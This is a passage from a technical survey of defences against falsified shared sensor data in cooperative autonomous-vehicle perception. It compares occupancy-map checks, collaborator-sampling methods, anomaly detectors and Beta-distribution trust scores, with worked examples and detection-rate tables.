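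Checking the attacker's scan on its own is unreliable, because the attacker can calculate what a real LiDAR would have measured. CARLO, which checks for laser beams that seem to pass through solid objects, did little better than guessing when the false points were consistent with solid surfaces blocking the beams. That version of the attack still worked more than 70 per cent of the time.

### Building the maps

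Each car builds its map from its own LiDAR scan. It removes points that are off the road, using a stored road map, and points on the ground, which it finds by fitting a plane. It then groups the remaining points into clusters, draws a tight outline around each one and marks the area inside as occupied. This step uses no neural network, so an object that the detector misses can still appear on the map.

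An area is free only if laser pulses reached the ground there and none hit an object. The car checks this in 360 one-degree sectors, and at different distances within each sector. Everything else is unknown, including the ground hidden behind an object and everything more than 50 metres away, where the points are too sparse. CAD stores the areas as polygons instead of grid cells, which keeps each map to about 10 kilobytes.

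Moving vehicles would cause false conflicts if the ego car compared maps from different moments. If the van at the junction is 2 metres wide and travels at 50 km/h, two genuine maps made 100 milliseconds apart differ over about 2.8 square metres of road at its front end.

To prevent this, each car tracks its clusters from one scan to the next and sends their motion with the map. The ego car moves each occupied area to where it should be at the time of the ego car's latest scan, and removes the area's new position from the sender's free ground. The strip the van has just left was never marked free, so it becomes unknown.

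### Comparing the maps and checking the boxes

The ego car first compares the maps with each other. If O_i is the ground that agent i marks occupied and F_j is the ground that agent j marks free, then

conflict = O_i ∩ F_j

for every pair of agents. Unknown ground conflicts with nothing, so an agent that could not see a place neither confirms nor contradicts a report about it. CAD ignores conflicts below a certain size, raises an alert for the others and then merges the maps.

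| Ego car's map | Other agents' maps | Merged map |
|---|---|---|
| Free or occupied | Any | Same as the ego car's |
| Unknown | Agree, apart from any that are unknown | What they agree on |
| Unknown | One free, another occupied | Unknown |
| Unknown | All unknown | Unknown |

Finally, the ego car checks the boxes from cooperative perception against the merged map:

possible false vehicle = box ∩ free ground

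possible missing vehicle = occupied ground − all boxes

CAD raises an alarm if either area exceeds its threshold. This check is necessary because the attacker can also falsify its occupancy map to match its other data. But to influence the ego car, the attacker has to change the final boxes, which can then conflict with the honest agents' maps.

Suppose the second car at the junction reports a fake van behind the truck, where the ego car cannot see and has to rely on others. The roadside unit's map marks the road there as free. If the second car's map leaves the place unknown, the merged map marks it free and CAD flags the van's box. But if the second car's map marks the place occupied, the two maps conflict and the merged map marks it unknown. One false map can therefore cancel a correct one and leave the box check with nothing to compare the van with, although the ego car still gets an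 alert about the conflict.

The ego car's own map always takes priority, so false maps cannot change the result wherever the ego car can see. This rule is harmful if someone spoofs the ego car's LiDAR, because the merged map then contains the phantom even if two collaborators found the road empty. Comparing the maps would still produce an alert. Zhang and colleagues rely on separate defences to detect the spoofing.

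### Detection rates in simulation

According to the paper's abstract, CAD detects 91.5 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 3 per cent in simulation. The detailed results are less favourable. In the table, "attacks flagged" is the share of attack scenarios in which CAD raised an alarm at the target. "All errors" also includes the detector's ordinary mistakes anywhere in the scene. All figures are in per cent.

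| Attack | Attacks flagged | All errors flagged | All errors flagged, ego car's map alone | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, adding | 83.8 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 2.0 |
| Early fusion, removing | 81.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
| Intermediate fusion, adding | 83.4 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 2.0 |
| Intermediate fusion, removing | 83.6 | 42.5 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Late fusion, adding | 80.8 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 2.7 |

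The paper does not explain why the headline figure is higher, but that figure may leave out attacks that failed. Dividing the share of flagged attacks by the attack success rate gives an average of about 92 per cent for early and intermediate fusion, though this is a guess at the paper's calculation.

The false positive rate has a different unit from the detection rate. Zhang and colleagues computed it over whole LiDAR frames, and their wording suggests that they counted individual objects, though they don't define this exactly. The unit matters to a builder because, with 20 vehicles in view and ten frames a second, a 3 per cent false positive rate means six false alarms a second if it is measured per object, but about one every three seconds if it is measured per frame.

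Most of the false alarms concerned real vehicles with badly placed boxes, so they had some basis. The rates come from frames under attack rather than ordinary driving, and Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results, apparently on the same scenarios. A car on the road needs thresholds fixed in advance, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

When the attacker removed a vehicle, CAD found only about 40 per cent of all errors. Many of the others were ordinary detector failures in areas too far away for the maps to cover.

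The ego car's own map accounts for most of the detection, and sharing maps adds 7 to 14 percentage points. The gain is modest for a cooperative defence, but the test scenarios did not depend heavily on cooperation. The targets were close to the ego car, and the honest cars' maps together covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of it. Sharing should add more where a truck blocks the ego car's view, if another honest agent can see past it.

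### Three cars at Mcity

Zhang and colleagues also recorded data at the Mcity test track, using three cars, each with a LiDAR, a precise positioning system and a radio. One car played the attacker, one the victim and one an honest collaborator. Each scene also included one or two ordinary vehicles.

The tests covered four traffic situations: a right turn at a green light, an unprotected left turn, a right turn at a T-junction and a merge from a parking place. Each situation had one attack that added a vehicle and one that removed a vehicle, making eight scenarios. Each recording lasted five seconds, for a total of 400 frames. The researchers applied the attacks to the recordings afterwards, so no car received false data while driving.

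Against early fusion, the attacks added a vehicle in 87 per cent of frames and removed one in 79 per cent. Against intermediate fusion, they added one in 92 per cent and removed one in 95 per cent. CAD had a true positive rate of 85.3 per cent and a false positive rate of 2.6 per cent.

In the right-turn scenario, the attacker fabricated a vehicle crossing the victim's path, and the driving software, Baidu Apollo, stopped the victim's car to give way. The false vehicle was in the victim's blind spot, but the honest car could see the ground there was empty. CAD flagged the false vehicle when it was 15 metres from the victim.

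In the merging scenario, the attacker removed a vehicle approaching from behind from the victim's detections, and Apollo reported a collision. CAD raised a warning 2.1 seconds earlier because the victim's own LiDAR had registered a cluster of points where the cooperative detector had produced no box. The victim could therefore detect this attack by comparing the final boxes with its own scan, without an honest collaborator.

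The paper's main text gives a warning time of at least 1.5 seconds in the other scenarios, but the appendix gives 1.5 seconds as the average. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs about 14 metres for an emergency stop, which leaves half a second to react.

The trials show that the method can work with real LiDAR data, but eight scenarios are too few to estimate its detection rate reliably. Even a system that misses 30 per cent of attacks would detect all eight about 6 per cent of the time. The 400 frames provide less evidence than 400 independent frames would, because consecutive frames of the same scene are very similar. Each trial also had only one attacker and one honest collaborator.

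### How large a conflict has to be

CAD needs a threshold because boxes and maps never match exactly, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues did not set one in 2024, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) put it at about 2.7 square metres in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*.

If an attacker invents a car 4.0 metres long and 1.8 metres wide on an empty road, its whole box lies on free ground, and the conflict is 4.0 × 1.8 = 7.2 square metres. If the attacker instead reports a real car of the same size 1 metre too far forward, and the ground around that car is free, only the front metre of the box lies on free ground, and the conflict is 1.0 × 1.8 = 1.8 square metres. With a threshold of 2.7 square metres, CAD flags the invented car but not the shifted one. The shift also leaves 1.8 square metres of occupied ground uncovered at the back, but CAD compares that area with a separate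 threshold instead of adding it to the conflict at the front.

The direction of the shift matters too. Moving the same box 1 metre sideways puts 4.0 square metres of it on free ground, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

A lower threshold would catch smaller shifts but flag more boxes that were reported honestly. In their own tests of CAD, Zhang, Zhang and Mao used a threshold of 1.7 square metres, which gave a false positive rate of 5 per cent on traffic without attacks. That threshold would be just low enough for CAD to flag the car reported 1 metre too far forward.

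The next table shows the trade-off for the same car. It assumes that honest boxes are correct lengthwise and have a typical sideways error of 0.22 metres, following a bell curve. This gives roughly the same 5 per cent at 1.7 square metres. The last column assumes ten honest vehicles in view and ten frames a second.

| Threshold, m² | Smallest forward shift flagged | Smallest sideways shift flagged | Honest boxes flagged | False alarms |
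|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.5 m | 0.68 m | 0.2% | One every 5 seconds |
| 1.7 | 0.94 m | 0.43 m | 5% | 5 a second |
| 1.0 | 0.56 m | 0.25 m | 26% | 26 a second |

Requiring a conflict to last for several frames would remove some of these alarms, but not those caused by a lasting error such as a wrong heading. An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay below it, as in the PosePert attack covered in a later section.

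The example favours CAD because it assumes free ground on all sides of the other car. If the ego car is directly behind, it cannot see the ground in front of the other car, so that ground is unknown and a forward shift creates no conflict there. That check can reveal the shift only if an agent can see the front of the car.

Area is a poor measure for small objects. A pedestrian half a metre across covers 0.25 square metres, so an invented one would not trigger an alarm at any threshold in the table. When Zhang and colleagues chose separate thresholds for pedestrians, CAD found 78.4 per cent of errors when the attacker invented a pedestrian, but the false positive rate rose to 14.5 per cent. CAD found only 38.2 per cent of errors when the attacker removed one. The altered traffic cone that both camera and LiDAR networks missed could still appear as a cluster of points on the map, but it would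 be too small to exceed a threshold meant for cars.

### What the method needs

CAD depends on overlapping views because it can expose a false box only if at least one honest agent sees that location. The simulated scenarios had three to five cooperating cars close together. On roads where about 1 per cent of cars have the equipment, the ego car will often have only its own map.

**Accurate alignment** matters because position and timing errors (covered in the previous section) create conflicts between honest maps. Zhang and colleagues added position errors of up to 0.2 metres and heading errors of up to 0.2 degrees, and the true positive rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Timing errors had a much larger effect. When they delayed about half of the scans by 100 milliseconds and switched off the motion correction, CAD found 35 per cent of errors in scenarios with added vehicles and 15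 per cent in those with removed vehicles. With the correction on, these rates rose to 60 and 40 per cent, but the rate for added vehicles was still well below the 80 per cent achieved without delays.

Real data can be harder to align than these tests suggest. In recordings from V2X-Real, Zhang, Zhang and Mao found large disagreements between boxes and maps even in frames without an attack. They attribute these disagreements to building the maps without stored road data.

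The bandwidth and computing time are manageable. Sending ten 10-kilobyte maps a second takes 0.8 megabits per second per car. That is about six times as much as a list of fifty boxes takes, but a small part of a 27-megabit channel. The whole process took 92 milliseconds on a computer in the car, so an alarm can arrive before the next scan is complete.

However, standard equipment may not send such maps. A receiver that gets an ETSI message can only estimate which space is free. If the sender's detector missed a vehicle, that estimate would wrongly confirm that the road was empty.

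Comparing maps works only if honest cars can see the areas that the ego car cannot. Adding a second attacker lowered the true positive rate by an average of 5 percentage points in simulation. An attacker may also try to make honest cars look dishonest, as in the TrustFlip attack, covered later. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote to identify the likely attacker when maps conflict, but this works only where honest cars outnumber dishonest ones.

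## Finding and excluding the agents that disagree

CAD requires agents to send occupancy maps in addition to their other data. Another group of defences uses only the feature maps that agents already share in intermediate fusion. These defences find and exclude collaborators whose feature maps make too large a change to what the ego car perceives.

### Small changes that wreck detection

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented the attack that prompted this work. A malicious car changed each number in its feature map by at most 0.1, too little for the map to look different. Changes computed to cause as many detection errors as possible severely degraded detection, while random changes of the same size did no harm. The table gives AP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.7, on LiDAR scans simulated from recordings of real drives. The number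 of cars includes the ego car and the attackers, who coordinated their changes.

| | 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 82.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| One attacker | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| Two attackers | – | 28.3 | 54.5 |
| Three attackers | – | 12.1 | 35.1 |

Honest cars dilute the attack because the network largely averages the maps it receives. A change of 0.1 in one of two maps shifts the average by 0.05, while the same change in one of six maps shifts it by less than 0.02. Taking the median instead raised average precision (AP) from 76.2 to 86.3 when one of six cars was an attacker. It lowered AP by about 2 points when there was no attack, because the median discards some of the information from honest cars.

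The attacker in these tests had a copy of the victim's network. An attacker without a copy, who intercepted messages and trained an imitation of the network, lowered AP with two cars only to about 72. Relying on attackers not having a copy is weak protection if all the cars run the same network.

Tu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked messages to the training data. With four cars, a detector trained against one attacker had an AP of 90.0 against one attacker but only 75.3 against three. Changing the attack method does more damage. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a detector against PGD, a standard algorithm for computing harmful changes in many small steps. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, its AP was 75.6 under PGD but only 43.2 under C&W, another standard attack, which is lower than the 64.1 the ego car scored on its own.

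### Drawing collaborators at random

Li and colleagues therefore proposed ROBOSAC, a defence that needs no examples of attacks. It assumes that honest collaborators mostly confirm what the ego car already detects, whereas an attack changes the picture drastically. For each frame, the ego car does the following:

1. It runs the detector on its own feature map alone.
2. It draws s collaborators at random and runs the detector on their maps combined with its own.
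3. It matches the boxes from the two runs and measures how much they differ.
4. If the difference is within a threshold, it uses the joint result. Otherwise, it draws again, up to N times, and then falls back on its own detections.

The number of draws depends on q, the chance that a random group contains no malicious agent, and p, the desired chance of finding such a clean group:

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), rounded up

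Li and colleagues calculate the probability that a group of s collaborators is entirely honest as q = (1 − η)^s, where η is the share of malicious collaborators. This treats the members of a group as independent draws, although the same car can't appear in a group twice. Suppose the ego car has five collaborators, two of them malicious, and draws a group of three. The probability that all three are honest is 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 = 0.1, but the formula gives 0.216.

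| Group size | Chance of a clean group, formula | Chance, exact | Draws for 99%, formula | Draws, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.1 | 19 | 44 |

The gap appears in the paper's own experiment, where, for groups of three, ROBOSAC found a clean group within 19 draws in only 86 per cent of frames, as the exact probability predicts.

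Many of these tests repeat groups that have already been drawn. Five collaborators form only ten different groups of three, so an ego car that never repeats a group needs at most ten tests. Testing the five collaborators one at a time takes five tests and should identify both malicious ones. Random groups make more sense when the ego car needs only a few partners from a large team. With 20 collaborators, four of them malicious, it finds a group of three with no malicious members within seven draws 99 per cent of the time.

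Each test took 27 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Li and colleagues used recordings with five frames a second, which leaves time for about seven tests per frame. At ten frames a second, there would be time for only three. Forty-four tests would take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers more than 16 metres.

They evaluated detection on 100 frames from one V2X-Sim scene with five collaborators. The next table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In all but the last row, one collaborator was malicious, and ROBOSAC searched for groups of three.

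| Collaborators used | AP |
|---|---|
| All five, no defence | 39.7 |
| None | 63.5 |
| ROBOSAC, one draw per frame | 69.8 |
| ROBOSAC, up to seven draws per frame | 77.3 |
| Three that are known to be honest | 78.0 |
| All five, no attacker | 81.3 |

Even a single draw was better than driving alone, because the ego car ignored the group if the test failed. With seven draws, it regained nearly all the benefit of three honest partners. These figures come from only one scene, which is limited evidence.

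The formula also requires the share of malicious agents, which the ego car normally doesn't know. Li and colleagues estimate it by testing all five collaborators together, then groups of four, and so on. This gave the right answer in at least nine of ten runs, but took about 8 tests in total with one malicious agent and 59 with four. In a stable team, the ego car can do this once and keep the group it finds, but it has to start again whenever its partners change, as they constantly do at a busy junction.

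### Splitting the team in half

CP-Guard, which Hu and colleagues later extended in *CP-uniGuard*, also tests groups of agents against the ego car's own result, but does not need to know how many agents are malicious. Its test counts match those of a simple search that tests each half of the team, accepts a half that passes and keeps splitting a half that fails. With one, two, three or four malicious agents among five, this search takes an average of 4.8, 6.6, 7.6 or 8 tests. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 4.79, 6.60, 7.59 and 8.00 for CP-Guard in *All Vehicles Can Lie*.

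Splitting works best for a large team with few malicious agents. Finding one malicious agent among 16 collaborators takes eight tests, half as many as testing each collaborator individually. In a team of five with two or more malicious agents, however, individual testing takes fewer tests.

Both versions measure disagreement with a consistency loss, which compares the joint result with what the ego car detects alone. CP-uniGuard also adjusts the threshold for this loss while driving, using two sliding time windows. This should reduce false alarms when the ego car enters a different kind of scene. But because the threshold depends on recent data, an attacker who increases the changes slowly could also shift it.

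ROBOSAC and CP-Guard both look for a large disturbance across the whole scene, so they can miss a single false vehicle. Suppose the ego car detects nine vehicles alone, and a group's joint result contains the same nine plus a van behind the truck. Nine of the ten boxes match whether the van is real or invented. A tolerance tight enough to reject the invented van would also reject a real one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with a subtle effect on the output could bypass ROBOSAC. Zhang and colleagues built that kind of targeted attack when they tested CAD, and later work developed it further.

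### Testing each collaborator for unusual data

The ego car can check whether each collaborator's data look normal instead of searching for a group with no malicious members. This takes one test per collaborator, regardless of how many are malicious. "Normal" is hard to define, because an honest car across the junction sends a very different feature map from one in the next lane.

**MADE**, by Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, combines two measures. The first, the match loss, shows how much a collaborator disturbs the objects that the ego car detects by itself. For each object, it is

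loss = max(c − c′, 0) + (1 − IoU)

where c is the detector's confidence in the object from the ego car's data alone, c′ is its confidence after adding the collaborator's map, and the IoU compares the two boxes. If confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.85 and the boxes have an IoU of 0.9, the loss is 0.15. If confidence drops to 0.2 and the IoU to 0.3, it is 1.4. MADE averages the loss over the objects.

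The average is taken over what the ego car already detects, so a vehicle that only the collaborator saw adds little or nothing to it. This keeps honest agents from being excluded for having a better view, but it also lets a made-up vehicle go undetected.

The second measure uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the changes that honest collaborators cause in the ego car's feature map. It reconstructs such changes well, so a large error suggests that a collaborator sent something unusual.

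MADE sets its thresholds from stored honest data. For each measure, it computes a p-value:

p-value = (1 + honest cases with a value at least as large) / (1 + all honest cases)

If 27 of 2,800 stored cases have a match loss at least as large as the new one, the p-value is 28/2,801, or about 0.01. MADE flags an agent if either of the agent's two p-values is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. The intended false positive rate is 5 per cent. The table shows the percentage of agents that MADE flagged on V2X-Sim for attacks that changed the feature map by up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2.

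| | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents, match loss alone | 66.7 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Malicious agents, both measures | 59.3 | 95.8 | 94.7 |
| Honest agents, match loss alone | 15.0 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Honest agents, both measures | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 |

Adding the autoencoder roughly halved the false alarms but did not find more attackers. The weakest attack often went undetected, though it also did the least harm, lowering AP from 61.8 to 53.3 with no defence.

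MADE doesn't train on attacks, so new attack methods are no harder for it to detect as long as they have unusual effects on what the ego car perceives. It does need data from honest agents in scenes similar to the current one. With one malicious agent, the normal version reached an AP of 58.5, while a variant that used no stored data and compared the agents present with each other reached 45.9.

MADE tests agents separately, so colluding attackers can escape detection if each one does too little damage to stand out. When a single attacker controlled all three collaborators, AP with MADE was 44.0, lower than the 49.6 the ego car would have scored by ignoring them.

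*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained classifier to identify malicious collaborators. It subtracts each collaborator's aligned feature map from the ego car's and feeds the difference to an image-recognition network, which labels the sender honest or malicious. The network learns the boundary between the two from 42,200 labelled examples, which Hu and colleagues produced from V2X-Sim using five kinds of attack. Training also pulls honest examples together in the network's internal representation and pushes malicious ones away, widening the gap between the groups to help the network detect attacks it has not seen.

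CP-Guard+ runs its classifier before object detection, so the ego car doesn't have to repeat detection for every test. It processed a median of 70 frames a second, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC.

To test the classifier on unseen attacks, Hu and colleagues left one kind of attack out of the training data each time and measured how often the classifier detected it. All figures are percentages for changes of up to 0.25.

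| Attack | Found, included in training | Found, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, many small steps | 100 | 100 |
| BIM, many small steps | 100 | 100 |
| C&W, many small steps | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM, one large step | 94.2 | 79.7 |
| Random noise | 92.9 | 81.0 |

CP-Guard+ wrongly flagged at most 0.6 per cent of honest cases in these tests. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because PGD and BIM are similar attacks, and leaving one out of the training data still leaves the other in. All the examples also come from the same simulator. On full object detection with one attacker and changes of up to 0.5, CP-Guard+ did better than MADE against PGD (an AP of 69.5 versus 64.8) but worse against C&W (60.6 versus 64.7).

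In *CP-uniGuard*, Hu and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same researchers, criticise the approach, arguing that real malicious feature maps are hard to collect for training and that an attacker may develop a method the training data do not cover.

### Doing without a trusted ego car

All these methods take the ego car's own data as the standard. If someone spoofs its LiDAR, honest collaborators disagree with it and the ego car excludes them. Yu and colleagues propose PRBI (Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference), which compares results with the previous frame instead. Traffic changes little in a fraction of a second, so two successive pictures should contain mostly the same boxes. PRBI measures this as

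similarity = matched boxes / (boxes now + boxes before − matched boxes)

If each frame has ten boxes and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. In their tests on V2X-Sim, similarity was around 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 with one. They set the threshold at 0.35.

When the joint result falls below this threshold, PRBI splits all the vehicles, including the ego car, into two groups. It runs the detector on each group and compares both results with the last accepted frame. If the split is random, each liar has a one-half chance of landing in a particular group. With k liars, that group is clean with probability (1/2)^k. The share of checks passed, η, therefore gives an estimate of the number of liars:

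k = log2(1/η)

If a quarter of the checks pass, the estimate is two liars. Yu and colleagues tried random splits of five vehicles over 21 to 40 frames. With one, two, three and four liars, the shares of checks that passed were 0.491, 0.258, 0.103 and 0.045, which give estimates of 1.0, 2.0, 3.3 and 4.5.

PRBI speeds this up by making the splits less random. It scores each vehicle by how often its groups have passed, both recently and overall. If PRBI currently estimates that there are two malicious vehicles, it puts the two most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other. If there are actually three, at least one is among the rest, so both groups fail and the estimate rises. If there are two and PRBI has ranked them correctly, the rest pass and the estimate falls slightly. These changes correct the estimate when it drifts from the true number. Once the estimate has settled,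 PRBI excludes that many vehicles.

It needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame with five vehicles, on top of the usual detection. Yu and colleagues report 7.1 checks for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for CP-Guard. The ROBOSAC figure assumes it tries to find all the honest collaborators in one group, which is the setting that requires the most checks.

With two of the five vehicles malicious, the AP of one common detection system fell from 80.7 to between 10.7 and 17.0, depending on the attack. PRBI restored it to between 68.8 and 71.9, which is 85 to 89 per cent of the pre-attack AP. The paper's abstract reports a recovery of 79.4 to 86.9 per cent of pre-attack precision, but according to the detailed results, these percentages are the share of the lost AP that PRBI regained. CP-Guard came close, averaging 68.4 over the three attacks compared with 69.9 for PRBI, and was marginally better with one of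 the other fusion methods.

PRBI identified every malicious vehicle in these tests, usually within two to five frames. When two of the five vehicles were malicious, it also excluded some honest ones, at a rate of 4 to 11 per cent depending on the settings. Larger teams take much longer. The estimate needed about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, or about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds at five frames a second. PRBI can exclude some suspects during that time, but the ego car may have left the junction before PRBI identifies the rest.

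### When the first frame is false

PRBI needs a correct first frame, and Yu and colleagues assume it has one. This may be reasonable for a team that has worked together since before the attack, but a car in traffic keeps meeting new agents, and an attacker can send false data in its first message. That data then becomes part of the reference. Honest vehicles that report the real scene fail the comparison, while a group that includes the attackers may pass. The proof that the estimate converges doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that groups with attackers fail and groups without them pass.

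The ego car could use its own detections as the first reference, before accepting any messages. That would again assume the ego car can be trusted, although only for one frame. The car could also require two groups with no members in common to agree on the first reference, which works only if both have seen much the same area.

A gradual attack is possible even if the first frame is correct, because PRBI replaces the reference after every accepted frame. If a liar adds one false vehicle to a scene with ten real ones, the similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, which is higher than the similarity between most pairs of honest frames. The frame is accepted, and the false vehicle becomes part of the next reference. Yu and colleagues argue that a liar who passes the check has not affected perception significantly. That is true when the effect is measured by AP, but one false van at the junction can be enough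 to make the ego car brake.

The published procedure also stops testing once the estimate has stabilised. It assumes the attacker chose a fixed set of vehicles beforehand, so it would not detect a collaborator that starts sending false data later.

### Comparing the methods

These papers don't show which method detects objects best. With one malicious agent on V2X-Sim, ROBOSAC has an AP of 77.3 in its own paper, about 62 in *CP-Guard+* and about 52 in *MADE*. The detectors, scenes and attacks differ, and the two later papers ran ROBOSAC as a competitor to their own methods. The table therefore compares what the methods need, including computation. In the table, a "test" is an extra run of the detector.

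| Method | Trusted reference | Liars tolerated | Cost per frame | Sensing lost by leaving out honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Ego car's detections | Tested with up to 4 of 5 collaborators; needs an estimate of their share | 5 to 10 tests on average to find all honest agents among five | 3.3 AP points when it uses three of five honest agents |
| CP-Guard and CP-uniGuard | Ego car's detections | No estimate needed; CP-Guard tested with up to 4 of 5 | CP-Guard: 5 to 8 tests on average with five agents | Depends on the threshold, since every agent that passes stays |
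| MADE | Ego car's data and stored honest data | Tested with up to 3 of 3 collaborators; weaker if they collude | One test per collaborator | 0.7 AP points on V2X-Sim and 4.4 on DAIR-V2X, without an attack |
| CP-Guard+ | Ego car's feature map and labelled examples | Tested with up to 2 | One run of the classifier per collaborator | At most 0.6% of honest cases flagged on unseen attacks |
| PRBI | Previous frame | All but one vehicle, possibly including the ego car | 2.5 tests on average with five vehicles | 0 to 11% of honest vehicles excluded |

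A defence that tolerates many malicious collaborators may still leave the ego car with little help. If four of five collaborators are malicious, the defence can at best leave the car with one honest partner, and that partner may not be able to see the area a truck hides from the car.

The last column matters most in everyday driving, because attacks are rare but false exclusions reduce the ego car's accuracy all the time. The effect can be large. On DAIR-V2X, which has one car and one roadside unit, the car had an AP of 65.0 with the unit's help and 59.4 without it, so sharing added 5.5 points. With MADE running and nobody attacking, AP was 60.6, so the defence removed about four fifths of the benefit of sharing. The autoencoder seems to be responsible, since the match loss alone lowered AP by only 0.1 points.

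Under a medium-strength attack, MADE raised AP on the same dataset from 36.6 to 59.2, a gain of 22.6 points. It loses 4.4 points on ordinary frames, so it improves average AP only if more than 16 per cent of frames are under attack. For the match loss alone, the threshold is about 0.5 per cent. AP understates the danger of an attack, so a builder might use MADE even if attacks were much rarer, but the comparison is a good reason to test each part of a defence on ordinary traffic before adding it.

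AP would also hardly change if a defence excluded the only agent that can see the van. Methods that keep a trust score, such as MATE and LUCIA, can reduce an agent's influence without discarding everything it reports.

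## Keeping a trust score for each agent

Excluding an agent after a single conflict works badly, because honest agents make mistakes and malicious ones often send correct data. Suppose an honest agent's reports conflict with the others in 10 per cent of checks and a malicious agent's in 40 per cent. An ego car that excludes an agent at every conflict excludes the honest one in 10 per cent of checks and still accepts 60 per cent of the malicious one's reports. If it instead counts conflicts over 20 checks and excludes any agent with five or more, it has about a 4 per cent chance of excluding the honest agent and a 95 per cent chance of excluding the malicious one.

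At ten checks a second, this takes two seconds, and the percentages hold only if the checks are independent.

A trust score keeps such a count continuously, and the ego car can use it to give an agent less weight without discarding everything the agent reports. PRBI also records how often each vehicle's groups pass, but uses the record to choose which vehicles to exclude.

### From agreements to a score

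A common way to represent trust is the Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust). Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). Beta(1,1) is flat, so all trust values are equally likely. In the simplest version, each agreement adds 1 to α and each conflict adds 1 to β. Starting from Beta(1,1), eight agreements and two conflicts give Beta(9,3), with a mean trust of 9/12 = 0.75.

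The distribution also narrows as evidence accumulates. Its standard deviation is 0.12 after the ten checks, but 0.04 after 80 agreements and 20 conflicts, when the mean is 0.79. A designer can also choose a starting distribution that reflects prior trust in an agent. If a well-protected roadside unit starts at Beta(18,2), with a mean of 0.90, the same eight agreements and two conflicts lower its trust only to 0.87.

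### How MATE gathers evidence

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, use Beta distributions to estimate trust in a group of cars and roadside units. Each agent sends a central computer its position, an outline of the area it can see, and its tracks, which are objects it has followed over several frames. The computer merges the tracks into one picture. MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, keeps a distribution for each agent and each merged track. Trust in an agent helps find the source of false data, while trust in a track shows which objects are doubtful.

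1. **Estimate what each agent can see.** Software projects the agent's LiDAR points onto the ground and takes the farthest point in each direction as the limit of its view. Several earlier systems assumed a fixed circle, which would penalise an agent for missing a van behind a truck.
2. **Compare this with what it reports.** MATE matches the agent's tracks with the merged ones. A merged track that the agent should have seen but did not report is a conflict. A track outside its view has no effect on its score.
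3. **Turn the result into evidence.** Each piece of evidence has a value v and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1. For the track, v is 1 if the agent reports it and 0 if the agent should have seen it but didn't, and c is the agent's mean trust. For the agent, v is the track's mean trust if the agent reports the track, and 1 minus that trust if it doesn't. Here c is 1 minus the variance of the track's trust, so well-established tracks count for more.
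4. **Update the distributions.** MATE adds c × v to α and c × (1 − v) to β, first for the tracks and then for the agents.
5. **Weight the fusion.** When an agent's report would move a track's estimated position, MATE multiplies the movement by the agent's trust, raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, a report that would normally move the van by 1.5 metres moves it by only 0.3 metres if the sender's trust is 0.2. MATE flags tracks with low trust but keeps following them, because they still provide evidence about the agents.

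Suppose the second car, with a trust of 0.75, reports a phantom van where the ego car and the roadside unit, each with a trust of 0.9, see empty road. The track starts at Beta(1,1). The second car's report adds 0.75 to α, and the other two agents together add 1.8 to β, which puts the track's trust at 0.38. The second car then receives evidence with a value of 0.38, and the other two agents each receive evidence of 0.62. In the next frame, the second car's report counts for less, which lowers the track's trust further.

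This feedback can also favour the attackers. If three dishonest cars, each with a trust of 0.5, report the phantom and only a roadside unit with a trust of 0.95 contradicts them, the track's trust rises to 0.56, so the cars gain trust while the unit loses it. If the cars had started at 0.25, the track's trust would be 0.47 and the feedback would favour the unit. MATE can therefore resist a dishonest majority if the designer knows in advance which agents deserve more trust. Hallyburton and Pajic make the same argument, but leave a full test of such starting values to later work.

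MATE has no proof of convergence, because an attack can begin at any time. It also treats the trust values as independent, even though each depends on others. It needs a trusted central computer and correct positions for the agents, but not a trusted ego car.

### One lie among many true reports

An attacker that reports ten real vehicles and one phantom gets about ten pieces of positive evidence for each negative one. If MATE weighted them equally, the attacker would keep a high score. MATE therefore multiplies the weight of clearly negative evidence by a factor that the designer sets. During tuning, Hallyburton and Pajic tried factors of 1 to 20 for agents and 1 to 10 for tracks.

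The table shows where two agents' trust would settle with different factors. Each agent has ten real vehicles in view and misses 5 per cent of them, but the dishonest one also reports a phantom in every frame. The calculation assumes that MATE already has the correct trust for every track.

| Factor for negative evidence | Honest agent | Dishonest agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
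| 5 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

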